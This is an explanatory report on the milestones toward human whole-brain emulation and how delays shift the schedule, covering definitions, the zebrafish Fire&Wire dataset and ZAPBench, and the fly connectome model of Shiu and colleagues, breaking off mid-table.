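# Milestones toward human whole-brain emulation, and what a delay at each one does to the schedule

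## What counts as a whole-brain emulation, and the milestones in order

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that covers nearly all the neurons of a brain and reproduces the brain's behaviour by simulating the internal processes that cause it. Nobody has built one for any animal. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so people planning a human emulation expect to emulate smaller brains first, starting with a larval fish and a fly, then a mouse.

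The plan goes back to a 2007 workshop at Oxford. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the workshop's discussions into a roadmap, with milestones that run from a worm to a human. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveyed progress on each part of the work and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide pursue whole-brain emulation directly. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons, the physician who led that project, estimated dates and costs for the remaining steps.

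### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another machine's software by reproducing how that other machine works inside. A simulation only has to get the outputs right. They wrote the difference down in symbols. Let a system have a state x, which changes from moment to moment by a rule f, given an input I, and which yields an output O by a second rule g:

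x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the system if, when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same as the system's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. If the outputs match only because someone tuned G to make up for a wrong F, the model is a simulation.

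If an emulation had to keep behaving exactly like the original, no brain could be emulated. Brains are probably chaotic, so even a near-perfect copy would eventually diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does something the original might well have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a diary. A language model trained on one person's diary will write convincing new entries in that person's style. If it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory trace, or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, since a great many different brains could have produced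 the same pages.

"The same internal causes" doesn't specify how much detail an emulation must copy. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum states. In an informal poll, most workshop participants chose the three levels that run from spiking neurons, through ion channels and membrane voltages, to the concentrations of chemicals inside each part of a cell. This assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level well above atoms, finer detail stops affecting what happens on the larger scale. Computers have this property, since a logic operation gives the same result whatever the exact currents in the chip, but turbulent water doesn't. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent water in this respect. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered it an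 open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and this uncertainty is the main scientific reason for starting small.

### The minimum conditions

On the website of their report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, set a floor. Below it, a model does not count as an emulation at all:

- It includes approximately all the neurons. "Whole brain" means at least 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.
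- Its wiring follows an accurate connectome, a map of the neurons and of the synapses that join them.
- It distinguishes the different types of cell.
- It represents each neuron by at least a "point neuron", a unit that adds up its inputs as if they all arrived at one spot and fires when the sum is high enough.
- It runs on the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal. That means milliseconds.

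The full text of the same report sets a lower threshold for "whole brain", at 90%. The choice of threshold determines whether a well-known fly model by Shiu and colleagues (2024) qualifies. The model contains about 127,400 neurons, which is 91% of a whole-brain count of 140,000, so it meets the 90% threshold but not the higher one.

The connectome condition rules out more models. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The team inferred the wiring from brain scans, which Schons notes were a million times too coarse to show a single cell. By the definitions above, the result is a human-sized simulation rather than an emulation.

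Meeting the floor does not show that an emulation is accurate. The floor also leaves out plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns. Schons would require plasticity of any viable emulation, along with some non-neuronal cells and the hormones and other chemicals that adjust neural activity. Leaving out plasticity matters because a model could satisfy all five conditions and never learn anything. That might be tolerable in a fly that only has to feed and groom, but it would make a human emulation unsuitable for almost any purpose people have in mind.

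Emulations can be generic or person-specific. A generic emulation behaves like a typical member of its species, and its builders may pool data from many individuals. A person-specific emulation is meant to keep one individual's memories and character. Sandberg and Bostrom place the two at successive levels of success, on a scale that starts with a parts list of the brain. At the generic level, the model must show the full range of species-typical behaviour and learning, and at the next level it must resemble the original brain more than it resembles any other. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic because no single animal will supply enough data.

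### Recording, mapping and modelling

Recording comes first because it needs a living animal. Electrodes pick up single spikes with millisecond precision, but only from nearby cells, a few thousand at most. In calcium imaging, researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the glow through a microscope. They have filmed about a million neurons in the mouse cortex at once, but at two frames a second, which is too slow to separate single spikes. Voltage imaging films the electrical signal itself and can catch each spike. In a larval zebrafish it has covered 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at more than 200 frames a second, though Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the data come from a single fish.

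Researchers can also use optogenetics, in which they add light-sensitive proteins to chosen neurons and switch those neurons on or off with light. Recordings alone show only which neurons fire together, so researchers switch one of them to test whether it drives the others.

Mapping the wiring destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope, which is sharp enough to show single synapses. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one. People have to find and repair these errors by hand, which is called proofreading. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, whose branches are longer and more tangled. Another method, expansion microscopy, swells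 the tissue in a gel to as much as twenty times its size, so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. Dyes can then also mark particular molecules, most of which don't show up in electron microscope images.

Modellers turn all this into equations. Each digital neuron is a formula with adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the cell recovers after a spike and how strongly each synapse affects its target. Even a simple digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 of these numbers. A connectome shows which neurons connect and at how many synapses, but not how strongly one affects another. Modellers therefore adjust the numbers until the digital neurons fire like recorded ones. This works best with an aligned dataset, in which the recordings and the connectome come from the same individual.

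Aligned datasets of whole brains are realistic only for tiny animals. To sample every neuron of a mouse 200 times a second, an instrument would have to collect 14 billion measurements a second. Recording a million neurons at two frames a second yields only 2 million, 7,000 times too few. Light also scatters too much in brain tissue for microscopes to image far below the surface. Dead tissue presents no such barrier, since it can stay in a laboratory for as long as the imaging takes. Maps of large brains will therefore be far more complete than recordings, and modellers will have to supply the missing data by structure-to-function inference, which means predicting how a neuron or synapse behaves from its shape, its connections and its molecules. That method does not yet work, and much of the schedule depends on it.

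The sizes below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), adult | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Zebrafish larva, 5–7 days old | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ (without the nerve cord) |
| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

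The jump from fly to mouse is much larger by brain volume than by neuron count. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain but roughly 11,000 times the volume, so there is about twenty times as much tissue to image and trace per neuron. From mouse to human, the neuron count rises about 1,200-fold and the volume roughly 3,000-fold.

### Three tests of an emulation

A model can meet every minimum condition and still be wrong. A validated emulation has passed tests of its activity, its response to intervention and its behaviour, all of which its builders fixed beforehand. Fixing the tests beforehand matters because a model with millions of adjustable numbers can usually be made to produce the result its builder wants. Zanichelli and colleagues ask for all three kinds of test and complain that the field has no agreed standard for any of them.

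For the activity test, the builders fit the model to some of the recordings, then compare its predictions with what the real neurons did in the rest. Ideally, the rest include kinds of situations that don't appear in the recordings used for fitting.

Passing this test alone does little to show that a model is an emulation. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead without any model of the worm's biophysics. The networks are useful, but by the definitions above they are simulations rather than emulations.

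The intervention test compares what happens in the animal and in the model when an experimenter switches particular neurons on or off. If two neurons always fire together, the first may be driving the second, or a third may be driving both, and a recording may look identical in either case. Silencing the first neuron distinguishes the two cases, because the second stops firing only if the first was driving it. This test is the most direct check of whether a model reproduces the causal relationships between neurons.

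The last milestone is behaviour in a body. The model receives signals from simulated or robotic senses, drives muscles or motors, and has to act as the animal would. This test reveals small errors that a short recording would miss, because every movement changes the next sensory input. But a model can also imitate an animal's behaviour without copying its brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a virtual fly that walks and flies along the paths of real flies, using an artificial network trained for the task, with none of the fly's own wiring.

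The fly model of Shiu and colleagues is an example of partial success. They took the wiring from the fly connectome and fitted one number, overall synapse strength, to the known response to sugar. They then compared the model with calcium imaging, flies with particular neurons silenced, and flies with neurons switched on by light. Of 164 predictions, 91% were right. But the model had no body, its neurons were silent unless stimulated, and the tests mainly covered feeding and grooming.

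### What waits for what

Eight milestones remain before a working human emulation. They depend on one another in different ways, so the effect of a delay on the schedule depends on which milestone is late.

Some steps have a physical prerequisite, meaning they need something that an earlier step makes. Others have an evidence gate: the work could start now, but nobody should scale up a method that has not worked on a small brain. Others have a funding gate, because funders won't pay for the next, larger project until a demonstration persuades them. Some work is a parallel branch, which can go ahead independently and be combined with the main work later.

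1. *Record and map one whole zebrafish brain.* The larva is transparent, so microscopes can film most of its neurons. This step waits for no other milestone.
2. *Build a fly emulation that passes its tests.* Researchers already have the fly's connectome, so nothing physical ties the fly to the fish. The link is evidence: the fish shows how well wiring and activity from one animal pin down a model.
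3. *Learn to infer function from structure.* The physical prerequisite is a set of small brains in which researchers have measured both, since predictions need something to be checked against.
4. *Map the wiring of a whole mouse brain.* This is largely a parallel branch. It needs microscopes, storage and automatic proofreading, and none of these depends on a working fly. A programme of the US National Institutes of Health already aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.
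5. *Build and test a mouse emulation.* The mouse connectome and the rules of inference are both physical prerequisites. The fly supplies the evidence that the approach works, and that evidence in turn has to open the gate of money.
6. *Preserve a human brain well enough to scan.* Another parallel branch, and one that can start at any time.
7. *Scan and reconstruct a human brain.* A well-preserved brain is the physical prerequisite, and money is the larger obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues think a mouse emulation is likely to be the result that sets off massive investment at human scale.
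8. *Run the human emulation and show that it works.* The scan must exist, the inference rules must hold for human neurons, and someone must have a large enough computer.

Few of these links are physical. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise argued in 2008 that no single technology has to be finished before the others can advance. They also did not think it essential to begin with the simplest animal. This matters because the worm still has no emulation, although its wiring has been known since 1986.

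Only the physical prerequisites hold regardless of what anyone decides. A step that is waiting for money can start early if one rich funder decides not to wait, though Sandberg and Bostrom caution that extra money can scale up scanning and computing fairly easily but does much less to fill gaps in the understanding of neurons. A step that is waiting for evidence can also start early, but the work may have to be redone. For example, if the fly work shows that a model needs to know which receptors sit at each synapse, a team that has already scanned a mouse brain without those labels may have to start again with another mouse.

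Sandberg and Bostrom's original list includes a large mammal between the mouse and the human, to test how well memory and individuality survive the process and to study safety. Schons omits this step and goes straight from mouse to human. Including it would add a step to the schedule.

### Critical path and slack

In project planning, the critical path is the sequence of dependent steps that sets the earliest possible finish. Slack is how late a step can be before it delays that finish.

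The durations in this three-step example are invented. Mapping a mouse brain takes 6 years, and learning to infer function from structure takes 9. These two steps can run in parallel, but building the mouse emulation needs both results and takes another 4 years. The emulation is finished after max(6, 9) + 4 = 13 years. The critical path runs through inference and building, and mapping has 9 − 6 = 3 years of slack.

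If the mapping runs 2 years late, the final date doesn't change. If it runs 5 years late, it ends in year 11 and becomes part of the critical path, and the emulation arrives in year 15, 2 years behind schedule. Inference has no slack, so even a 1-year delay there moves the finish by a full year. Finishing the map in 3 years instead of 6 would not make the emulation arrive any sooner.

### The baseline dates and costs

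Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, within three to eight years of 2026, for about $100 million. A convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these estimates optimistic and bases them on dozens of conversations with experts and on technological trends.

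The error bars are wide and extend only toward higher costs and later dates. Costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer, pushing it into the 2040s, and the human emulation 20 to 50 years longer, pushing it to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Schons's mouse and human figures both assume success with a small brain, and the human date also assumes success with the mouse. Schons gives no probability for these successes, so "the late 2040s" is the date for a human emulation if things go right, not a best guess at when one will exist. The date is also for a generic human; Schons treats emulating a particular person as a further and more speculative step.

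In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research centre in Seattle, repeated the range of three to eight years for the fish and the fly and placed a human emulation "a few decades away". This adds little independent support, because Anton Arkhipov, an investigator at the institute, co-wrote the 2025 report.

Extrapolating from current equipment costs, Schons estimates that a first human connectome alone would cost about a hundred billion dollars, which is more than the tens of billions budgeted for the entire human emulation. The baseline therefore assumes that mapping will become several times cheaper by the 2040s.

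Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously and cites PATHFINDER, a Google Research tracing tool that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. But Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across dozens of sequential steps, many of them limited by tissue chemistry and by lab skills that take years to learn. The argument is convincing for fixing, staining and recording from live animals, but much weaker for proofreading and model fitting, which are already computing jobs. Speeding up those jobs would bring the final date forward only if they are on the critical path.

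## Recording and mapping one whole zebrafish brain

The first milestone is an aligned dataset of the activity and wiring of one vertebrate's whole brain. The larval zebrafish comes first because it is small and transparent, so a microscope can see most of its 100,000 or more neurons while the fish is alive. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) calls it the only vertebrate species in which anyone can currently film whole-brain activity cell by cell. Its behaviour is also varied enough to be worth modelling. At six days old, the fish adjusts its swimming to changing currents, hunts small prey and remembers dangerous places (Lückmann and Januszewski, 2025, *Improving brain models with ZAPBench*).

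Researchers lose that view as the fish grows up and its skull turns to bone. *A 2.5 µm adult Danionella cerebrum atlas joins BrainGlobe* (Bahramani, 2026) describes a relative, *Danionella cerebrum*, that never grows bone over its brain, which would let researchers film an adult. But the work on the zebrafish larva is years ahead. The main effort is Fish Fire&Wire, a joint project of Google Research, Harvard University and the Janelia Research Campus, a Howard Hughes Medical Institute laboratory in Virginia.

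### From a live fish to an aligned dataset

The fish carried a gene for a calcium indicator that sits in the nucleus of each neuron. The team paralysed it with a toxin, set it in jelly and attached electrodes to its tail, which picked up the nerve signals for swimming even though the fish could not move. A projector showed moving stripes under the fish, and whenever it tried to swim, a computer slid the stripes backwards to mimic forward movement. Throughout, a thin sheet of laser light swept through the brain. The microscope completed a stack of 72 planes, 4 micrometres apart, every 0.914 seconds and collected 7,879 stacks in about two hours.

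The fish went through nine conditions. In one, the stripes' response to its swimming switched between weak and strong every 30 seconds, and the fish had to adapt. In another, nothing it did had any effect for 15 minutes, which is a way to study how fish give up. The rest included flashes, rotating stripes, light on one side only, and darkness.

Turning this film into data on single neurons took a good deal of computing. The brain shifted and deformed during the session, so the team warped every frame back onto a reference image. People outlined 2,176 neurons by hand to train a segmentation program, which then found 71,721 probable neurons. The activity of each is its change in brightness relative to a baseline:

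ΔF/F = (F − F₀) / F₀

F is the brightness at a given moment, and F₀ is the resting brightness, estimated from the dimmest moments in a window of about six minutes.

After filming, the team prepared the same fish for electron microscopy and imaged it at 4 nanometres per pixel in slices 30 nanometres thick. To trace the neurons, the software uses what Google calls a flood-filling network, which starts at one pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). The resulting fragments go to the proofreaders.

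Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* estimates the proofreading at about 35 person-years for roughly 140,000 neurons. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is 27 minutes per neuron, close to the time fly neurons need. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the full cost of reconstruction in recent larval fish projects at about $100 per neuron. At that rate, a whole fish brain would cost around $14 million.

The last step is to find each filmed cell in the electron microscope images. This is hard because fixing, staining and slicing all distort the tissue. In *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection*, Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues matched two kinds of image of another fish. They roughly aligned the images using blood vessels and unusually shaped neurons, reduced each image to a cloud of points (one per cell body), and adjusted the clouds until they had 9,421 unambiguous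 landmarks. They accepted matches only within 10 micrometres of a landmark, which left out about 30% of the labelled neurons.

For the Fire&Wire fish, Lueckmann and colleagues reported good preliminary matches for about 45,000 cells in 2025. Chen (2026) reported in *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* that the team could look up both activity and wiring for most of the brain's neurons. Matching errors are particularly harmful because they pair one neuron's activity with its neighbour's wiring, which makes the wiring seem to explain less than it does.

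### ZAPBench, a forecasting contest

The film is already public, and ZAPBench (the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark) turns it into a contest. A model receives either 4 frames of activity, under four seconds, or 256 frames, nearly four minutes. It must then predict the next 32 frames, about half a minute. The score is the mean absolute error. For a forecast h frames ahead, over N neurons and T starting times, it is

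MAE(h) = (1 / TN) Σₜ Σₙ |predicted activity − recorded activity|

and lower is better. In eight of the conditions, 70% of the data is for training, 10% for choosing between models and 20% for testing. The condition with light on one side is for testing only.

Lueckmann and colleagues tried five trained models. With the short context, the best was a U-Net, an image-processing network that works on the three-dimensional video instead of the extracted traces. Its lead was largest when predicting the next frame. With four minutes of context, the lead mostly disappeared, and four of the five models performed about equally well.

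The trained models usually beat naive guesses, but by less than one might hope. When predicting 32 frames ahead with the short context, only 53 of 120 model runs beat the naive guess of repeating each neuron's average response to the same stimulus.

The most interesting result for emulation is that, among the models that worked from the extracted traces, the one that combined information across neurons was not clearly better than those that forecast each neuron from its own past. Knowing what a neuron's partners have just done ought to improve the forecast. The U-Net also draws on many neurons at once, and Lückmann and Januszewski suspect that it owes its lead to the spatial relationships between cells. Perhaps frames nearly a second apart hide most of the interactions, or perhaps a model given only traces can't pick out the few relevant partners from 71,721 candidates. A connectome would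 identify those partners.

AI systems have since worked on the forecasting problem. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a forecasting program and searches the versions for the most promising ones to develop. *Aster* (2026) describes a similar system and compares errors in predicting the next frame from the short context. The U-Net, trained for 36 hours on 16 high-end chips, had an error of 0.0182. Aster matched that error with 1/190 of the computing, and the system of Aygün and colleagues reached 0.0176.

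That is an improvement of about 3%, and it is hard to say whether that is a lot. The brain is partly random, so even a perfect model would make some errors, and nobody knows how large they would be.

### What the calcium film lacks

A calcium film taken once a second shows a smoothed version of the neurons' activity. The fastest known spiking in zebrafish is about a hundred times faster than that frame rate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used voltage imaging to film larval brains 200.8 times a second (*Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*). Their microscope takes more than 180 pictures of the brain in the time the Fire&Wire microscope took one.

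This shows the order in which neurons fire. When the fish saw something, neurons fired in sequence across the optic tectum, the main visual area of the fish's midbrain. During bursts that occurred without any stimulus, the sequence ran across the cerebellum and the medulla, further back. A modeller needs this timing because a neuron that fires after another can't have caused it to fire. But Wang and colleagues obtained voltage traces from only about a quarter of the brain's neurons.

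Calcium imaging also doesn't show what kind of cell is glowing. Legorreta, Fleishman and Hesselink (2026), in *Whole-Brain Co-Mapping of Gene Expression and Neuronal Activity at Cellular Resolution*, present a method, WARP, that does. They filmed the brain during several behaviours, expanded the tissue, measured which genes were active in each cell, and matched those cells to the film. They could then define more than 2,000 groups of neurons by function, gene expression and location together. Most neurons with matching gene expression were also more strongly correlated in their activity. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to predict a neuron's behaviour from its molecules, because gene activity can be measured in dead tissue.

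WARP does not trace wiring, though. Researchers would have to combine these methods on a new fish to get timing, genes and wiring from the same animal, because the Fire&Wire fish has already been sliced.

### The connectome is out as a draft

In March 2025, Lueckmann and colleagues reported that software had traced the whole volume and that specialists were proofreading it. That September, Zanichelli and colleagues expected a full fish connectome "soon". In 2026, Janelia said the work was "not yet complete" and promised a relatively complete snapshot of the draft by the end of July. On September 3, Januszewski and Jain announced that a preliminary version of the combined dataset was out and called the fully proofread map "upcoming".

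Google Research's *Open datasets* nevertheless calls the release "the first complete connectome for a vertebrate", but also a draft. Both descriptions can be true if "complete" means that the map covers the entire brain, not that people have finished correcting it. It is unclear how much correcting remains, because Janelia gives the total effort but not the share already done.

So the finished map has slipped, though not disastrously. Modellers can request the draft and start work, and later snapshots will replace it as the proofreading improves. However, Janelia grants access on condition that nobody submits a paper or preprint using the data before December 1, 2027. Even if the proofreaders finished tomorrow, outside groups would have to hold back their results for about a year, so the proofreading could take somewhat longer without delaying those publications. The project could also choose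 to lift the embargo early.

### Fish1 and Fish1.5

Two other datasets have similar names and are easy to mistake for the finished milestone. Fish1 comes from Harvard and Google, and Fish1.5 from Harvard with laboratories in Paris and Konstanz.

| | Fish Fire&Wire | Fish1 | Fish1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of fish | 6 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Region imaged by electron microscope | whole brain | whole brain and front of spinal cord | part of midbrain and hindbrain |
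| Cell bodies, including non-neurons | about 190,000 | 187,053 | 62,745 |
| Cells with filmed activity | 71,721 | none | 15,017 |
| Visual conditions | 9, including darkness | none | 4 |

Fish1 includes labels for about 41,000 neurons showing whether they are excitatory or inhibitory, which a wiring map normally lacks. Before slicing, Petkova and colleagues used a light microscope to image fluorescent markers for the two types, and they then identified the marked cells in the electron microscope images. A connection is of little use to a modeller who doesn't know whether it excites or inhibits its target.

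Fish1 does not have a finished connectome. Harvard University calls it "comprehensive", whereas Google Research says that it is not a comprehensive map of the brain. Google's wording better fits the figures that Petkova and colleagues report. The automatic tracing contains no fully reconstructed neurons, and about 15% of the synapses it detects are false. It links just over 30% of synapses to a cell body on the receiving side, but fewer than 2% on the sending side. Both links are needed to identify a connection between two known neurons, so at most 2% of synapses can be used for this, and the figure is closer to 0.6% if the two sides are independent. Fish1 works well for studying particular circuits, for which Petkova and colleagues proofread about 1,500 cells.

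Harvard University's *Fish1.5* combines activity and wiring from one animal, but it covers only part of the brain, and the activity recording includes about a quarter of the cells in that part. It is still a big step up from 2022, when Svara and colleagues reconstructed a network of 208 neurons whose activity they had also recorded in the same fish, according to Google Research's *Neural mapping*. Fish1.5 can be used to test ideas about local circuits, but it can't support a whole-brain model because much of the input to those circuits comes from outside the imaged region.

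### When to call it done

The wiring map should be judged by the share of synapses that are traced to the correct neuron on both sides. The team could measure this by having people independently retrace a random sample of connections and counting how many were missing from the map or wrongly included. Covering the whole brain is easier than tracing its synapses correctly, and a whole-brain scan may not even show them. *Whole-brain serial-section electron microscopy in larval zebrafish* (Hildebrand, Cicconet et al., 2017) reports such a scan, but its resolution was too coarse to show synapses outside selected regions.

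The film leaves out much of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best fish recordings at about 80% of the brain, but if the fish has 140,000 neurons, as Janelia says, the 71,721 in the film are only 51% of them. Some of the missing cells lie on the underside of the brain, which the microscope could not image. Even if every recorded cell were matched to the wiring map, about half the neurons would have wiring but no recorded activity. The recording half of this milestone is therefore not done by the 90% or 95% standard for a whole brain, and proofreading the map cannot supply the missing recordings.

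The recording and map come from only one fish. Lueckmann and colleagues expect models of this fish to predict less well in others, because zebrafish brains are not all wired alike. With a single fish, nobody can tell a general rule from a peculiarity of that individual. One fish is enough for a first test of the method, but anyone who wants to apply the rules to a mouse should want at least a second fish, with none of its data used in the fitting.

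### The test that is waiting

The immediate use of the aligned dataset is to test whether knowing the wiring improves predictions of activity. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, ran a trial version of this test on a simulated fish with a known circuit of 36 units. They had an AI system search for models of the circuit, with and without a list of which connections exist. They trained the models on three kinds of visual motion and held out a fourth kind.

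Without the list, the search found models that predicted familiar stimuli extremely well but failed on the new one, while with the list it found a model that handled both. That model also recovered which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory, and roughly how strong they were, although the list contained neither. If the real fish is anything like this, the benefit of the connectome should appear in the condition that ZAPBench keeps out of training, and may not appear in ordinary test scores at all.

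In the same rehearsal, Lueckmann and colleagues removed the sensory input from the true circuit, and its predictions became worse than a simple average of recent activity. The circuit's activity died away, while the simulated fish, still watching moving stripes, stayed active. A correct wiring model of the real fish could fail for the same reason unless it is given the sensory input the fish received. The connectome should help here too, by showing which of the filmed cells are sensory.

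A fair version of the test would fit the same model with the real wiring, with no wiring, and with shuffled wiring that keeps the number of connections per neuron. If the model with the real wiring predicts the held-out condition best, that would be good evidence that the approach works, and the fly and mouse projects could build on it. A failure would be much harder to interpret. The simulation had perfect wiring, a recording of every unit and a sample every millisecond, whereas the real dataset has tracing errors, recordings of only about half the neurons and a frame every 914 milliseconds. Any of these three limitations could hide a real effect of the wiring. To rule out the slow frame rate as the cause, for instance, a team would have to record a new fish with voltage imaging, slice its brain, and then trace and proofread the wiring.

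## Building a fly emulation that passes its tests

The fly project has the opposite problem to the fish project. Researchers have finished wiring maps of adult flies, but nobody has filmed a whole adult fly brain cell by cell. Genetics fills part of this gap, because researchers can breed flies for optogenetics and run the intervention test on one cell type at a time.

### Three maps, two of them with a nerve cord

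FlyWire, a project centred at Princeton University, published the first map of a whole adult fly brain, taken from a female, in October 2024. The map contains 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. For most neurons, it also includes a prediction of the transmitter, the chemical the neuron uses to signal.

The FlyWire map ends at the neck, but the motor neurons for the legs and wings are further back, in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A modeller with only this map can follow a signal from the eye to the neck but not on to a leg. The motor neurons for the mouthparts are in the brain, which is why modellers have tested feeding more than any other behaviour.

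Two newer maps include the nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, June 2026) maps a female with about 160,000 neurons. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 3, 2026) maps a male's brain and cord, joined by an intact neck. MRC LMB, one of the laboratories that led the work on the male map, reports 166,700 neurons and 44 person-years of labour in its announcement, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

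The cord does much more than relay signals from the brain. Only about 1,300 descending neurons run from the brain to the cord, and *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* reports that they seldom connect directly to motor neurons; the cord's own circuits lie in between. Bates and colleagues found that the strongest influence on a motor neuron usually comes from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. For instance, loops that begin and end in a leg largely control that leg, while long-range neurons coordinate the loops. A model without the cord lacks most of these circuits, so its builders have to generate leg movements another way.

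Even a finished map lacks many synapses. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the male map, reports that 40.1% of the detected connections have a proofread neuron at both ends, compared with 18% for the female brain and cord. Both figures are far higher than the under 2% for the fish map Fish1, but most connections are still missing. If the losses fall evenly across neurons, every link shrinks by about the same proportion, and a modeller can compensate by strengthening all synapses together, but no uniform correction will repair the model if some cell types lose far more than others.

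Individual flies are wired much alike, which is a great advantage for anyone building a generic emulation. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to a cell type in an earlier map. Fewer than 5% of the neurons in the male brain belong to types that are unique to males or differ in form between the sexes. Modellers can therefore combine wiring from one fly with experiments on hundreds of others, which would be much riskier in an animal whose individuals vary more.

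### A brain model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a working model. They used an earlier snapshot of the map, so the model has 127,400 neurons instead of the finished map's 139,255. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that most of the missing cells are photoreceptors, the light-sensing cells of the eye. The missing cells hardly matter for a model of taste, and the finished map includes them.

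Every neuron in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which is a point neuron whose charge steadily leaks away. For neuron i, the equations are

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ → gᵢ + wⱼᵢ, each time a neuron j that connects to i fires

Here vᵢ is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and gᵢ is the input it is receiving from other neurons. In the first equation, the voltage moves towards V_rest + gᵢ at a rate set by T, which is 20 milliseconds. In the second, the input fades at a rate set by τ, which is 5 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage resets to −52 millivolts, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the neurons downstream.

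The connectome enters through the weights:

wⱼᵢ = (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

Suppose neuron j makes 20 synapses onto neuron i and excites it. Each spike from j then adds 20 × 0.275 = 5.5 millivolts to gᵢ. The voltage rises much less, because the input fades faster than the voltage can respond. For a neuron at rest, the equations give a peak rise of 0.87 millivolts, about 16% of 5.5, some 9 milliseconds later. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so neuron i will fire only if j fires in a rapid burst or other neurons also excite i. For a single spike to be enough, j would need about 160 synapses onto i.

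The sign of each weight depends on the neuron's predicted transmitter. If more than half of a neuron's output sites appear to release GABA or glutamate, the neuron counts as inhibitory and its output weights are negative. All other neurons count as excitatory, including the 7% or so that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, although these chemicals often adjust how other neurons respond instead of simply exciting them.

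Assuming that glutamate is inhibitory is risky, because it can excite or inhibit in flies and makes up about 24% of the transmitter predictions. When Shiu and colleagues treated it as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, so a mistake about one transmitter can change a circuit's behaviour even when the wiring is correct.

The team fitted only the 0.275 millivolts. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), to about 80% of its maximum rate. Everything else came from the map or from earlier work on flies. Fitting only one number left little room for the model to produce right answers for the wrong reason. Changing it by 30% in either direction still left accuracy at 85% or higher, so the results don't depend much on the exact value.

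The model makes many simplifications. All neurons share the same electrical properties, and their shapes have no effect. The model leaves out neurons that signal without spikes, as well as gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, which don't show up in the images. Every neuron is silent until something excites it, whereas many real neurons fire all the time.

The last assumption caused at least one identifiable error. Activating a cell type known as Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which in turn inhibits a third that drives feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by inhibiting the second neuron enough to release the third. This can't happen in the model because the second neuron is already silent.

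### How the predictions fared in living flies

For the largest test, the team bred flies in which red light switched on one of 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region. They fixed ten flies of each kind to a glass slide with nail polish, turned on the light and watched the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 of the cell types would lift the proboscis. Ten of the 11 did, and so did four of the other 95.

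The feeding predictions that are easiest to count came out as follows.

| Prediction | Cell types checked | Correct |
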